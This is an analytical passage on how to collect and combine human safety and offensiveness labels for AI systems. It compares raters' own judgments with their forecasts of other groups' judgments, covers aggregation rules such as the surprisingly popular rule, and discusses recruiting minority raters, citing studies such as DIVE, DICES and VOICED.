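Part of the gap may come from the form. Raters who see two similar questions side by side may assume the researcher wants different answers. A rater who scores an image 0 for themselves also can't give a lower score for others, so uncertainty about other people can only push the second score up. Giving each rater only one of the questions would be a simple fix for the first problem.

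### Is the higher score a better label?

If the label is meant to describe the pool, a higher score for others is better only when it is closer to what other people report. Neither Rastogi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues made this comparison, but the data are public, so anyone could. For each rating, a researcher would average how harmful everyone else who saw the image found it themselves, then check whether the rater's own score or their score for others was closer to that average.

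White raters' own harm scores averaged 0.24 points below those of the other ethnic groups, while their estimates of harm to others averaged 0.14 points above the other groups' own scores. Men's own scores averaged 0.23 points below women's, and their estimates for others averaged 0.16 points above women's own scores. For these two groups, asking about harm to others gave the more accurate average. For the other five groups it gave the less accurate one, and for Latinx, East Asian and South Asian raters the error was several times as large as the error in their own scores. The question might therefore help a company whose raters are less sensitive than its users, but it would probably mislead a company with a mixed pool. These averages are only a rough guide, because averages across 1,000 images can't show whether raters identified the images that others found harmful, which matters more for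 labelling.

Raters may agree more about how harmful an item would be to others than about how harmful it is to themselves. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues report 0.66 for harm to others and 0.57 for harm to oneself. However, they also write that raters were more consistent about themselves, which contradicts these figures. Greater agreement would make an average from a few raters steadier, but raters can also agree because they share a stereotype of what offends people.

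As with percentage forecasts, the value of a steadier but biased score depends on the number of raters. Suppose that raters' own harm scores for an image typically vary by 1.3 points from rater to rater, and their predictions of others' scores by 1.1 points. Both figures are invented. If the predictions were also biased by 0.32 points, as in DIVE, they would estimate the pool's average better than the raters' own scores only with four raters or fewer.

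The two questions also affect what researchers conclude about professional raters. Rastogi and colleagues compared their raters with professionals and automatic safety classifiers, using the higher of each rater's two scores, which was usually the score for others. They found that the professionals and classifiers missed many images that the raters considered harmful, especially biased ones. Some of that difference may come from the question rather than the people, because the comparison counts an image as harmful even if most raters were not bothered by it but expected others to be.

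If the aim is to find harms that few raters feel, raters' predictions of the average response don't need to be as accurate. A company could review an image again because a rater predicted that others would find it very harmful. The comment about the red paint would be useful here even if most people recognised the paint.

### Reminding raters of their own bias

A company can also encourage raters to consider other viewpoints while asking only for their own judgment. It can then still count each label as one rater's vote.

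The simplest perspective-taking prompt reminds raters that their opinions can distort their labels. Testing whether the reminder works requires a way to measure that distortion. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed comparing workers' opinions on a topic with the labels they give to statements about it. In a larger 2019 study, the same team asked workers whether statements were neutral or opinionated. Workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it.

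This kind of bias could also affect safety labels, for example when a rater decides whether a chatbot's answer about immigration is balanced. A reminder to set personal reactions aside makes sense there, because the rater is applying a definition that is supposed to be the same for everyone. It makes less sense when the question is whether a joke offends the rater, because it could remove the personal reaction that the company is paying to learn about. Warnings may also have little effect, as Krueger and Clement found when they warned students about false consensus.

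### Showing raters another person's view

A stronger method is to let raters see what someone else thinks and why. Duan, Ho and Yin (2020), in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, tested this in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In both, some workers labelled four items alone and the rest worked in pairs. Each worker in a pair gave an answer, saw their partner's, discussed it in a chat for up to two minutes, and then gave a final answer. Everyone earned a 20-cent bonus for each correct final answer.

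In the first experiment, workers sorted computer-generated faces into two styles that differed in both skin and hair colour. The researchers trained some workers with examples that made skin colour stand out and others with examples that made hair colour stand out, so each group tended to overlook the other feature. Of the 392 workers who provided usable data, 116 worked alone, 156 had a partner with the same training and 120 had a partner with different training.

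Workers with a differently trained partner were more accurate than those who worked alone, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.057, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The evidence of improvement was also borderline on easy and intermediate items, and there was no sign of improvement on difficult ones. A partner with different training helped no more than a partner with the same training (p = 0.956). Any benefit therefore seems to have come from talking to someone or thinking about the item twice, rather than from hearing a different perspective.

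The second experiment is closer to safety labelling because it used opinions that people already held. Workers decided whether political statements from a Pew Research Center survey were factual claims or opinions. Respondents to that survey tended to call statements factual when they suited their own political side. After a quiz on political values, 101 workers labelled statements alone, 136 with a partner of similar politics and 94 with a partner of different politics. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups overall (p = 0.193), or among liberals and conservatives separately.

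This null result doesn't rule out a useful effect. Each worker labelled only four statements, so individual accuracy varied a lot by chance. If workers were right about 70 percent of the time, an experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement of nine percentage points or less. Duan and colleagues chart accuracy and report p-values, but don't state the size of the differences in numbers.

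The chat logs suggest why the discussions achieved so little. Workers exchanged about three messages per item on average, and some never understood what their partner was looking at. They also didn't find out which answers were correct, so a worker who found a partner's reasoning strange couldn't learn that the partner was right. Duan and colleagues suggest giving workers more help in understanding each other, which would make every label more expensive.

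A company could instead recruit people with different views and combine their separate labels, as the title of *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* suggests. Unlike discussion, this keeps the raters' judgments independent, which the Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule both require. In a discussion, a rater who alone sees a harm may also give way to a confident partner. A company that wants raters to talk should therefore save their answers before they discuss an item, as the Mechanical Turk experiments did.

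The questions in both experiments also had correct answers, so the researchers could tell whether people's changed answers were better. Many safety labels and most preference data have no correct answers. If a perspective-taking prompt raised the average harm score from 1.0 to 1.3, the company would know that its raters had become stricter, but not whether they had become more accurate. To find out, it could give the prompt to a random half of the raters and include some items with known answers.

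## Can raters speak for a group they do not belong to?

A company that wants several members of a small group to judge every item may have to recruit many raters. In a pilot study on Mechanical Turk by Weerasooriya and colleagues, 66 percent of the 117 raters were Democrats, 23 percent were Republicans and 11 percent were Independents. At that rate, a company would need about 55 raters per comment to get six Independents. If Democrats could predict what Independents find offensive, the company could use the raters it already had.

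### Democrats, Republicans and Independents

Weerasooriya and colleagues' finished dataset, VOICED, contains 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 are about news in general, 600 contain the word "abortion" and 600 contain the word "gun". The researchers used nine automatic classifiers to choose the general comments, taking equal numbers that nearly all the classifiers labeled offensive, that nearly all labeled inoffensive, and that about half labeled offensive. About 20 people, including at least six from each political group, rated each comment for themselves and on behalf of the other two groups.

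The researchers took the majority answer in each group and compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two groups each call half of 100 comments offensive. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so if they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

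The table's "forecast" columns compare one group's predictions with what the target group said. The "own view" columns compare the forecasters' own opinions with the target group's. A company that skipped the forecast question would get these opinions instead of predictions.

| Forecasters | Target group | General, forecast | General, own view | Abortion, forecast | Abortion, own view | Guns, forecast | Guns, own view |
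|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
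| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

On general comments, the forecasts matched the target group's answers only slightly better than the forecasters' own views did, by less than 0.01 on average. On abortion comments, all six sets of forecasts matched those answers less well than the forecasters' own views did. Independents and Republicans mostly agreed on which abortion comments were offensive, but each group expected the other to judge differently.

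Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the hardest group to predict and the worst at predicting others. The results on the general comments support this, but the kappas for the six forecasts range only from 0.35 to 0.46. With 1,110 comments, chance alone can move a kappa by about 0.05 in either direction.

None of these kappas could have reached 1, even with perfect forecasts, because six or seven people are too few to establish what a group thinks. If 40 percent of Republicans would take offence at a comment, a majority of seven randomly chosen Republicans would still call it offensive 29 percent of the time. The study did not measure how well one Republican panel's majority judgment predicts another's, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from forecasting errors.

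Some of the errors look like real misunderstandings. One comment said that Donald Trump and everyone else associated with the Capitol riot should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to agree, but Independents did not. The groups may also object to different things. Of the general comments containing one common swear word, Republicans called 94 percent offensive and Democrats called 88 percent offensive. Democrats, but not Republicans, objected to a politely worded comment that dismissed concern about covid deaths as fear-mongering. A forecaster therefore needs to know what offends a group as well as how easily it takes offence.

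### When forecasters agree and are wrong

Since two groups made forecasts about each target group, the researchers could also compare the forecasts with each other.

| Target group | Forecasters compared | General | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats and Independents | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Democrats | Independents and Republicans | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Independents | Republicans and Democrats | 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

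On general comments, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about how Republicans would answer (0.49) more than any two groups agreed about anything else. Yet their predictions matched Republicans' own answers at only 0.37 and 0.35. A company with no Republican raters would see only the 0.49 and might take it as a sign of good data, because agreement between raters is a common check on quality.

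The abortion comments are a more extreme case. Independents and Republicans evidently shared an idea of what Democrats are like on this subject, since their predictions of what would offend Democrats agreed at 0.57, the highest figure for any pair of human groups in the study. But neither group's predictions matched the Democrats' answers better than chance.

The gun comments are harder to interpret. Even the groups' own views agreed no better than chance, including those of Democrats and Independents, who were the closest pair on general comments. Weerasooriya and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of the issue. Kappas near zero could also come from small panels, careless rating, or a set of comments that nearly all got the same label, which would make chance agreement very high. The forecasts failed on guns, but the groups may not have had stable opinions to predict.

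### How united is each group?

In their follow-up, Pandita and colleagues compared individual raters in VOICED instead of group majorities. Their main measure, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They calculated it for raters within a group and for raters in different groups, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. They also measured what share of a group gave its most common answer, how concentrated the answers were, and how often two groups' majorities matched.

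When raters judged for themselves, agreement within groups was 0.208 for Independents, 0.176 for Democrats and 0.139 for Republicans. Republicans agreed slightly more with everyone else (0.154) than with one another. The question of what Republicans find offensive may therefore have no clear answer, which would make their judgments hard to predict even for forecasters who understood them well. Pandita and colleagues suggest that Independents agreed most with one another because they include fewer people with extreme views.

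The next table shows the same measure for forecasts. The last column gives the result after the researchers removed raters with low quality scores.

| Forecast | Agreement among forecasters | Agreement with target group | After removing low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for Democrats | 0.164 | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| Independents for Democrats | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.231 |
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.172 | 0.127 | 0.166 |
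| Independents for Republicans | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.191 |
| Democrats for Independents | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.200 |
| Republicans for Independents | 0.141 | 0.171 | 0.200 |

When forecasters predicted the judgments of either party's members, they agreed with one another more than with the group they were predicting. The reverse was true for Independents, perhaps because people have no ready picture of a typical Independent.

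Pandita and colleagues conclude that Independents can stand in for both parties, so a company could save money by recruiting more of them. Independents were the best forecasters for both parties on this measure. Their forecasts for Republicans agreed with Republican raters (0.163) more than those raters agreed with one another. But all of these agreement figures are low. On the original study's general comments, Independents were also slightly worse than Democrats at predicting Republicans. The two analyses differ partly because Pandita and colleagues pooled all the comments, including those on abortion, where Democrats were worse than Independents at predicting Republicans. They also warn against relying on Independents when comments attack small groups in coded language that most people miss.

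To find low-quality raters, the researchers used CrowdTruth, a method that scores raters by how much they agree with others and allows for unclear items. Removing the 25 lowest scorers out of 726 raised agreement between forecasts and target groups by 17 to 38 percent. Some increase was inevitable, because the method removes people for disagreeing. It may remove careful raters with unusual views as well as careless ones.

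Pandita and colleagues also applied the method to a separate set of 5,000 comments with no forecasts. Internal agreement was at first 0.185 among Republicans, compared with 0.283 among Democrats and 0.292 among Independents. After the researchers removed 12 of the 232 Republicans, the Republican figure rose to 0.307, the highest of the three. A few raters can make a whole group look divided, and a company might then wrongly blame outsiders for failing to predict its judgments. In VOICED, however, Republicans still had the lowest internal agreement after the removals.

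### Why people misjudge their opponents

Psychologists have tested group forecasts on moral values as well as on offensive comments. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Graham, Nosek and Haidt had 2,212 Americans answer a questionnaire about moral values as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative. People knew which side cared more about each value, but they exaggerated the differences, even when answering for their own side. Liberals were the least accurate, so the Republicans' poor forecasts in VOICED may not reflect a general difference between the parties.

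People also misjudge who belongs to each party. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Ahler and Sood reported that Americans thought 32 percent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6 percent were. They thought 38 percent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2 percent did. A rater who is wrong about who belongs to a group will probably mispredict the group's reactions too, and raters who share the same misconception will make similar mistakes.

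Telling raters to imagine the other side's view is unlikely to fix this. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which people predicted things like a stranger's emotions or their spouse's opinions. People told to take the other person's perspective relied less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Overall, the instruction seemed to lower accuracy slightly, and it sometimes raised confidence. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy. For a labelling project, this suggests giving forecasters some of the target group's actual answers instead of asking them to imagine those answers.

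### Asking what share of a group would object

VOICED asked raters for a single answer on behalf of a whole group, which is hard to give if 40 percent of the group would be offended. *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked for percentages instead. The study used 120 online comments, half aimed at women and half at men. At least 50 women and 50 men rated each comment for themselves, which gave a much firmer benchmark than six or seven raters would. Another 258 people then predicted what percentage of women, of men, or of each group separately would call the comment toxic.

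When all raters cost the same, the forecasts were less accurate than ordinary labels from the target group at every budget. In the earlier invented example, forecasts were more accurate when there were few raters, but here their bias was too large. Forecasters overestimated how many people would object to mild comments and underestimated how many would object to toxic ones. They were less biased about their own gender than about the other, and those asked about both genders at once did better than those asked about only one.

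Outsiders' forecasts became worthwhile when labels from the target group cost ten times as much as forecasts, but mainly on very small budgets. For example, ten forecasts from outsiders were more accurate than one label from a member of the group. With a large budget, asking the group itself was still better.

Combining outsiders' forecasts with labels from the target group worked better than using forecasts alone. Duan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that estimates each forecaster's usual error, separately for toxic and non-toxic comments, and subtracts it. It then adjusts the estimate using one to three labels per comment from the target group. When those labels cost five or ten times as much as forecasts, this method gave the most accurate estimates on a limited budget, so forecasts reduced the number of group members needed but did not replace them.

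Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, added labels and forecasts from 97 non-binary people to this dataset, mainly to test language models, which forecast more accurately than individual people did. Human forecasters tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic. Errors were larger when people predicted another gender's answers, especially when women predicted men's. Averaging more forecasts improved accuracy at first but soon stopped helping, because the forecasters made many of the same errors.

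Amin and colleagues attribute the extra error to two mistakes that reinforce each other. A man predicting how women would judge a comment about harassment might underestimate how many women have experienced it, and also apply his own higher threshold for calling something toxic. If each mistake lowers his forecast by 10 points, he ends up 20 points too low, and his squared error is four times what either mistake would cause alone. They did not measure the two mistakes separately, and their theory doesn't predict that women would have more trouble with men than the reverse.

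### Religion, ethnicity and culture

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) covered more groups. They had 828 people in the United States rate 6,822 machine-written posts about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people and women. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders judged how toxic each post would be to that group. The outsiders were therefore forecasting the group's judgment, although they gave a score from 1 to 5 instead of a percentage.

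Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5 percent of posts. Some of these disagreements must be due to chance, because the panels were so small. If 30 percent of a group would call a post toxic, two panels of three from that same group would reach different majorities 34 percent of the time. But the scores also differed by more than chance would explain, and the direction depended on the group. Outsiders tended to overestimate the harm of posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. They more often underestimated it for posts about Asian people, which is the more worrying error if the aim is to catch harms that only a minority sees. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common. A company therefore could not correct these forecasts by adjusting them all by the same amount.

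The outsiders' labels were still useful for training. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested how often it matched group members' judgments. It matched them 64.3 percent of the time without this training, 72.3 percent after training on outsiders' labels, and 75.2 percent after training on members' labels. The difference between the two trained versions is about 19 of the 669 test posts. Training on both groups' labels combined gave 74.9 percent, so a company that can recruit only some of its raters from the group might lose little accuracy.

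Evidence about culture is more limited. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) collected judgments of whether hand gestures are offensive in 85 countries. It asked raters to consider whether other people, including religious people, older generations and minorities, could find a gesture offensive, instead of whether they were offended themselves. The raters all came from the same region as the gesture's audience, so their answers can't show how well outsiders would do.

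*ModelCitizens* has a similar gap for religion and ethnicity. Members of each group also answered on the group's behalf, so no rater recorded whether a post offended them personally, and three members are too few to estimate what share of a group would object. A better test would copy the gender study. For example, at least 50 Muslim raters would give their own reactions to each post, and non-Muslims would predict the percentage who object.

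## Do forecasts bring out concerns that few raters hold?

Outsiders often misjudge how members of a group will react, so their forecasts are a poor substitute for the group's own labels. The surprisingly popular rule could make use of these errors, because it picks answers that turn out to be more common than the pool predicted. If most raters don't realise that a joke will hurt members of a small religion, more people will object than the pool predicted, and the rule will label the joke harmful. Whether this corrects a mistake depends on why the minority objects.

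### Knowing more and being affected differently

Suppose one of the raters who object to the medical reply is a pharmacist who recognises a dangerous dose that the other raters missed. Most of them would change their labels if the pharmacist explained the problem. Raters like the pharmacist are a knowledge minority.

The members of the small religion may instead be a value minority. The other raters may understand exactly why the joke hurts and still think a chatbot should be free to tell it. Explaining the joke again would not change their judgments, because the two groups differ in how the joke affects them or in what they consider acceptable.

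Prelec and colleagues derived the surprisingly popular rule for cases where a minority knows the right answer, and Hosseini and colleagues also present it as a way to find the true answer when experts are outnumbered. There may be no true answer when the minority differs from the majority in values rather than knowledge.

Many items involve both kinds of minority. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Some of those who didn't object may not have known that the phrase refers to racist murders. Others may have understood the reference but not blamed the chatbot.

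### What could the rule be correcting?

Whether an outnumbered rater is right depends on which of Coyne's three accounts of what raters are for we use. On the extension account, raters apply the designers' judgment, so an outnumbered rater is right if the designers would agree. Majorities can often be wrong in this sense. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a varied group of Americans judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In 30 percent of them, in-house safety experts said "unsafe" and the majority of raters said "safe". The opposite happened in 4 percent. The researchers had deliberately included many conversations with "unsafe" labels, so these figures don't describe ordinary chats.

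The rule might recover some of the experts' labels if the raters who agreed with the experts also knew that most other raters wouldn't. The DICES raters made no forecasts, so the data can't show whether the rule would do so. A company with its own experts could simply ask them about disputed items.

On the evidence account, Coyne distinguishes two kinds of things that raters can help the designers learn. One is a fact, such as whether a chatbot's advice about a dose is correct, and here the rule serves its intended purpose. The other is what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a word offensive. If 30 percent of a representative pool finds it offensive, the answer is 30 percent, give or take sampling error. A forecast of 15 percent shows only that the raters misjudged one another. For questions of this second kind, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage instead of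 reducing it to a yes or no.

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) goes further and treats the average judgment on a subjective matter as a reasonable definition of the standard, rather than an estimate of a hidden one. On that view, the majority can't be wrong about the standard, so the rule has nothing to correct.

On the authority account, votes count because of who cast them. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. If 70 of 100 representative raters want one policy and 30 want the other, the 30 could win under the rule just because the raters had expected only 15 people to side with them.

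There are better arguments for protecting a minority on this account. Coyne notes that people accept losing a vote more easily if they have other chances to win. A small religious group that loses every vote about its own religion has no such chances. Coyne suggests that giving some groups' votes extra weight may be justified in cases like this. The extra weight would help the group whether or not other raters foresaw its objections. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly treats raters as voters whose disagreements can be legitimate, so choosing how to combine their labels means choosing a voting rule.

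The two kinds of minority may overlap. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of a group are well placed to judge whether a statement harms that group, because they would suffer the harm and probably know most about it. If the harm is a fact that members can see and outsiders tend to miss, the members are also a minority that knows something most raters don't, and the rule's logic applies to them. It doesn't apply if outsiders know about the harm but disagree about how much it matters.

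### The same objections with different forecasts

The rule can give opposite labels to replies that upset the same number of people. In each of these four invented cases, 30 percent of raters say "unsafe".

| Reply | Average forecast | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a dangerous dose that few people recognise | 15% | Unsafe |
| Jokes about a religious custom that few outsiders know | 15% | Unsafe |
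| Jokes about a religious taboo that everyone knows | 35% | Safe |
| Gives correct advice about a drug that was the subject of a false scare | 35% | Safe |

The labels for the two medical replies are correct, because the dose is dangerous and the scare led people to object, and to expect objections, without good reason. The labels for the two jokes are harder to defend. Both jokes offend the same share of raters, but only one is labeled unsafe, because the pool underestimated how many raters would object to it. Under this rule, a minority's concern is outvoted if the pool already knows about it. If the group with the little-known custom explained it in the press and the forecast rose from 15 to 35 percent, the joke's label would change to "safe" even if nobody became less offended.

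Raters who object can make "unsafe" less likely to win by overestimating how many people agree with them, since their forecasts count toward the average. If the 30 objectors forecast 50 percent "unsafe", that label wins only if the other 70 forecast less than about 21 percent on average. If only five raters object and they forecast 50 percent, the other 95 must average less than about 2.6 percent. People who think in round numbers may say 5 percent, so the rule could miss very small minorities even when hardly anyone else had thought of their concern.

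### Random clicks can look like a hidden concern

A few accidental clicks can make the rule label a harmless recipe unsafe, and careless rating makes this more likely. If a tenth of raters click "safe" or "unsafe" at random, about 5 percent of the pool will call the recipe unsafe. If the average forecast was 2 percent, the rule will then label the recipe unsafe. A larger pool doesn't help, because the share of random clicks stays the same.

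Smaller pools would have the same problem on most items. With 32 raters, roughly as many as Google's project had for each image, a single "unsafe" vote is 3 percent of the total, which exceeds a forecast of 2 percent. If each vote on a harmless item has a 5 percent chance of being "unsafe", 81 percent of harmless items will get at least one such vote.

The result also depends on the careless raters' forecasts. If they pick these at random, averaging 50 percent, while everyone else forecasts 2 percent, the overall average rises to 6.8 percent and the recipe is again labeled safe. But if they leave the forecast slider at zero, the false alarm remains. Replacing the average with the median to limit the effect of a few wild guesses would also bring back the false alarm.

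A tenth is a realistic share of poor raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people who judged the 350 conversations, for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Not all 19 clicked at random, and those who always chose "safe" would have missed real concerns rather than reported false ones.

Removing careless raters can also remove people who hold a real minority view. Homan and colleagues, who studied these conversations together with 990 others, first flagged raters who gave the same answer repeatedly, took an unusual amount of time or disagreed with others unusually often. They then checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before excluding 31 people in all. This check gave some protection to careful raters with unusual views.

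### Forecasts as labels and as pay

Using the average forecast as the label tends to erase concerns that the majority can't imagine. Suppose ten of 100 raters belong to a group, and all ten object to a coded insult that nobody else recognises. The other 90 forecast that 1 percent of raters will call it unsafe. The ten know that outsiders will miss the insult, so they correctly forecast 10 percent. The average forecast is 1.9 percent, whereas counting votes would have given 10 percent.

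The Bayesian truth serum favours the same concerns as the surprisingly popular rule, because it also rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. It therefore encourages minority raters to report a concern only if they expect the pool to underestimate how many raters will object. With the well-known taboo, they would score higher by answering "safe".

If a company used the serum to set raters' pay and the rule to choose labels, offended raters who switched to "safe" for the money would lower the vote for "unsafe", which was already too low to win.

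### Using the gap to choose items for review

A company could instead send items with a large gap between votes and forecasts to a reviewer. Checking them takes some of the reviewer's time, but the gap doesn't decide the label. A pharmacist could check the dose, and someone who knows the religion could explain the joke. This use makes sense for both kinds of minority, because the reviewer can find out which kind is objecting.

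The company still has to decide how large a gap should trigger a review. The table compares two policies for a pool of 32 raters. The company could review an item if the share of "unsafe" votes is at least ten percentage points above the average forecast, or it could review any item with at least five "unsafe" votes, regardless of the forecast. The vote shares and forecasts are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

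| Reply | Share who would say "unsafe" | Average forecast | Chance of review with a ten-point gap | Chance of review with five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless recipe with random clicks | 5% | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| Small concern that few expected | 10% | 3% | 21% | 21% |
| Dangerous dose | 30% | 15% | 79% | 98% |
| Joke about a well-known taboo | 30% | 35% | 3% | 98% |
| Sound medical advice that some people always distrust | 15% | 15% | 10% | 54% |

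Counting votes works at least as well as the gap on the first four replies. The gap is better only on the last one, where the forecasts show that the objections are routine. Forecasts could therefore save reviewers time if the normal number of objections varies a lot between items and raters know roughly how it varies. A company would still need a separate way to catch well-known concerns, which the gap almost always misses.

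Neither policy is good at finding concerns that few raters hold. A group that makes up a tenth of the pool has about three members among 32 raters, which is too few to give any reliable signal.

### What varied groups of raters notice

DICES and Google's DIVE dataset show how often such concerns come up, because both contain many ratings per item from raters recruited from several groups. To see what an ordinary project would miss, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five DIVE ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the images that were usually unsafe by the group's average rating but safe by the others' average.

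South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each had between 24 and 28 such images, about 6 percent of the 450 chosen for possible bias. In each category of harm, women flagged between 9 and 14 images that men did not, as well as most of the images that men flagged. The usual safety checks would probably have missed many of the biased images. The majority label from professional raters and the labels from two automatic classifiers were all "safe" for 307 of the 450 images and all "unsafe" for only 16.

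Broad categories can hide the groups that differ most. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, the same ratio that Pandita and colleagues used for political parties. The ratio was 1.12 for all Black raters, but 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27 and 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. In DICES, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone after accounting for other traits, but they did find differences for some combinations of the two. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to report a problem.

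*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* looks for the reasons behind such differences in DICES. It describes models trained on each group's majority labels to learn which rules the group seems to apply, and compares those rules with the ones behind the overall majority vote. A reviewer could learn more from a rule that only one group applies than from a count of votes, though the paper does not claim that group membership causes people to follow the rule.

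Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that groups may use the same harm scale differently, so different scores don't always reflect different levels of concern. If one group gives a 3 where another gives a 2 for the same level of worry, comparing their averages will make the first group look more concerned. Mishra and colleagues suggest checking whether a group gives its higher scores to the more serious items.

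A wider comparison suggests that such missed items are fairly common. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. Only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified, including DICES and DIVE. The researchers grouped the raters' countries by how their populations answered a worldwide survey of values. They estimate that for about 10 percent of the items, a pool without enough cultural variety would be likely to label the item safe even though raters from some cultural backgrounds would consider it unsafe.

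However, group membership only weakly predicts how an individual rater will judge. Age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences between individual raters, and cultural background also accounted for about 5 percent. A company that recruits by group will hear concerns it would otherwise miss, but it shouldn't expect the members of a group to agree.

### Recruiting the people affected

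A company can recruit more members of an underrepresented group instead of using forecasts to detect the group. Hiring more raters at random is an inefficient way to do this. If the group makes up a tenth of the pool, five randomly chosen raters will include none of its members 59 percent of the time, and 15 will include none 21 percent of the time.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters judging 500 items. The raters were split into a majority and a minority that truly disagreed on a fifth of the items. Recovering the minority's opinion with 92 percent accuracy took five labels per item when the minority made up 30 percent of the raters, and more than 15 when it made up 10 percent. They therefore advise making sure that each group has enough raters instead of just collecting more labels.

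Recruitment also works for concerns that everyone knows about. In the religious taboo example, the rule doesn't count the group's objections because they are expected, but a company that asks ten members of the religion will still hear them.

### Keeping each rater's label

Developers can also train models on individual raters' labels, so that a small group's objections don't disappear before training starts. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports that a model trained to predict each rater separately did at least as well as standard models on seven subjective tasks. It also better predicted which items people would disagree about. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from grouping raters who tend to agree and predicting each group's labels. This took less computing than a separate model for each rater, and it doesn't require the company to know which groups matter.

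A model trained on every label also learns from the careless ones. NUTMEG, the method that Ivey and colleagues tested in their simulation, tries to separate carelessness from real disagreement. It assumes that each group has one correct label for each item, and that a rater either gives that label or answers carelessly. It therefore takes frequent disagreement with one's own group as a sign of carelessness, but not disagreement with the majority that the whole group shares. In simulations, NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one correct label for everybody.

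This would help with the random clicks on the recipe, since they would come from every group and fit no pattern. It would help less with the pharmacist, because a pharmacist who kept disagreeing with others of the same age or gender would look careless unless the company recorded raters' professions.

Ivey and colleagues trained models on real data to predict how different groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of text. NUTMEG improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, which is closer to safety labelling. After reading the offensiveness data, they concluded that people disagreed mostly as individuals rather than as groups, for example about whether swearing makes an encouraging comment offensive.

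### Predicting what the targeted group would say

When a project has too few raters from a group, a model can estimate the missing labels. Fleisig and colleagues built one with two parts. The first identifies the groups a comment could harm. The second predicts how offensive a particular rater would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, using the text, the rater's demographics and their answers to a short survey about life online. Together, the two parts predict how members of the targeted group would rate the comment. A company can then send the comment for review if the predicted ratings differ from the majority's view.

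Predictions of the targeted group's average rating had an average error of 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model with no information about the raters. On comments that the group found at least somewhat offensive, the error in predicting its members' ratings was 0.80 points instead of 0.96. These are clear improvements, but an error of 0.80 is still a fifth of the scale. In a check of 100 comments, the first part identified exactly the right groups for 58.

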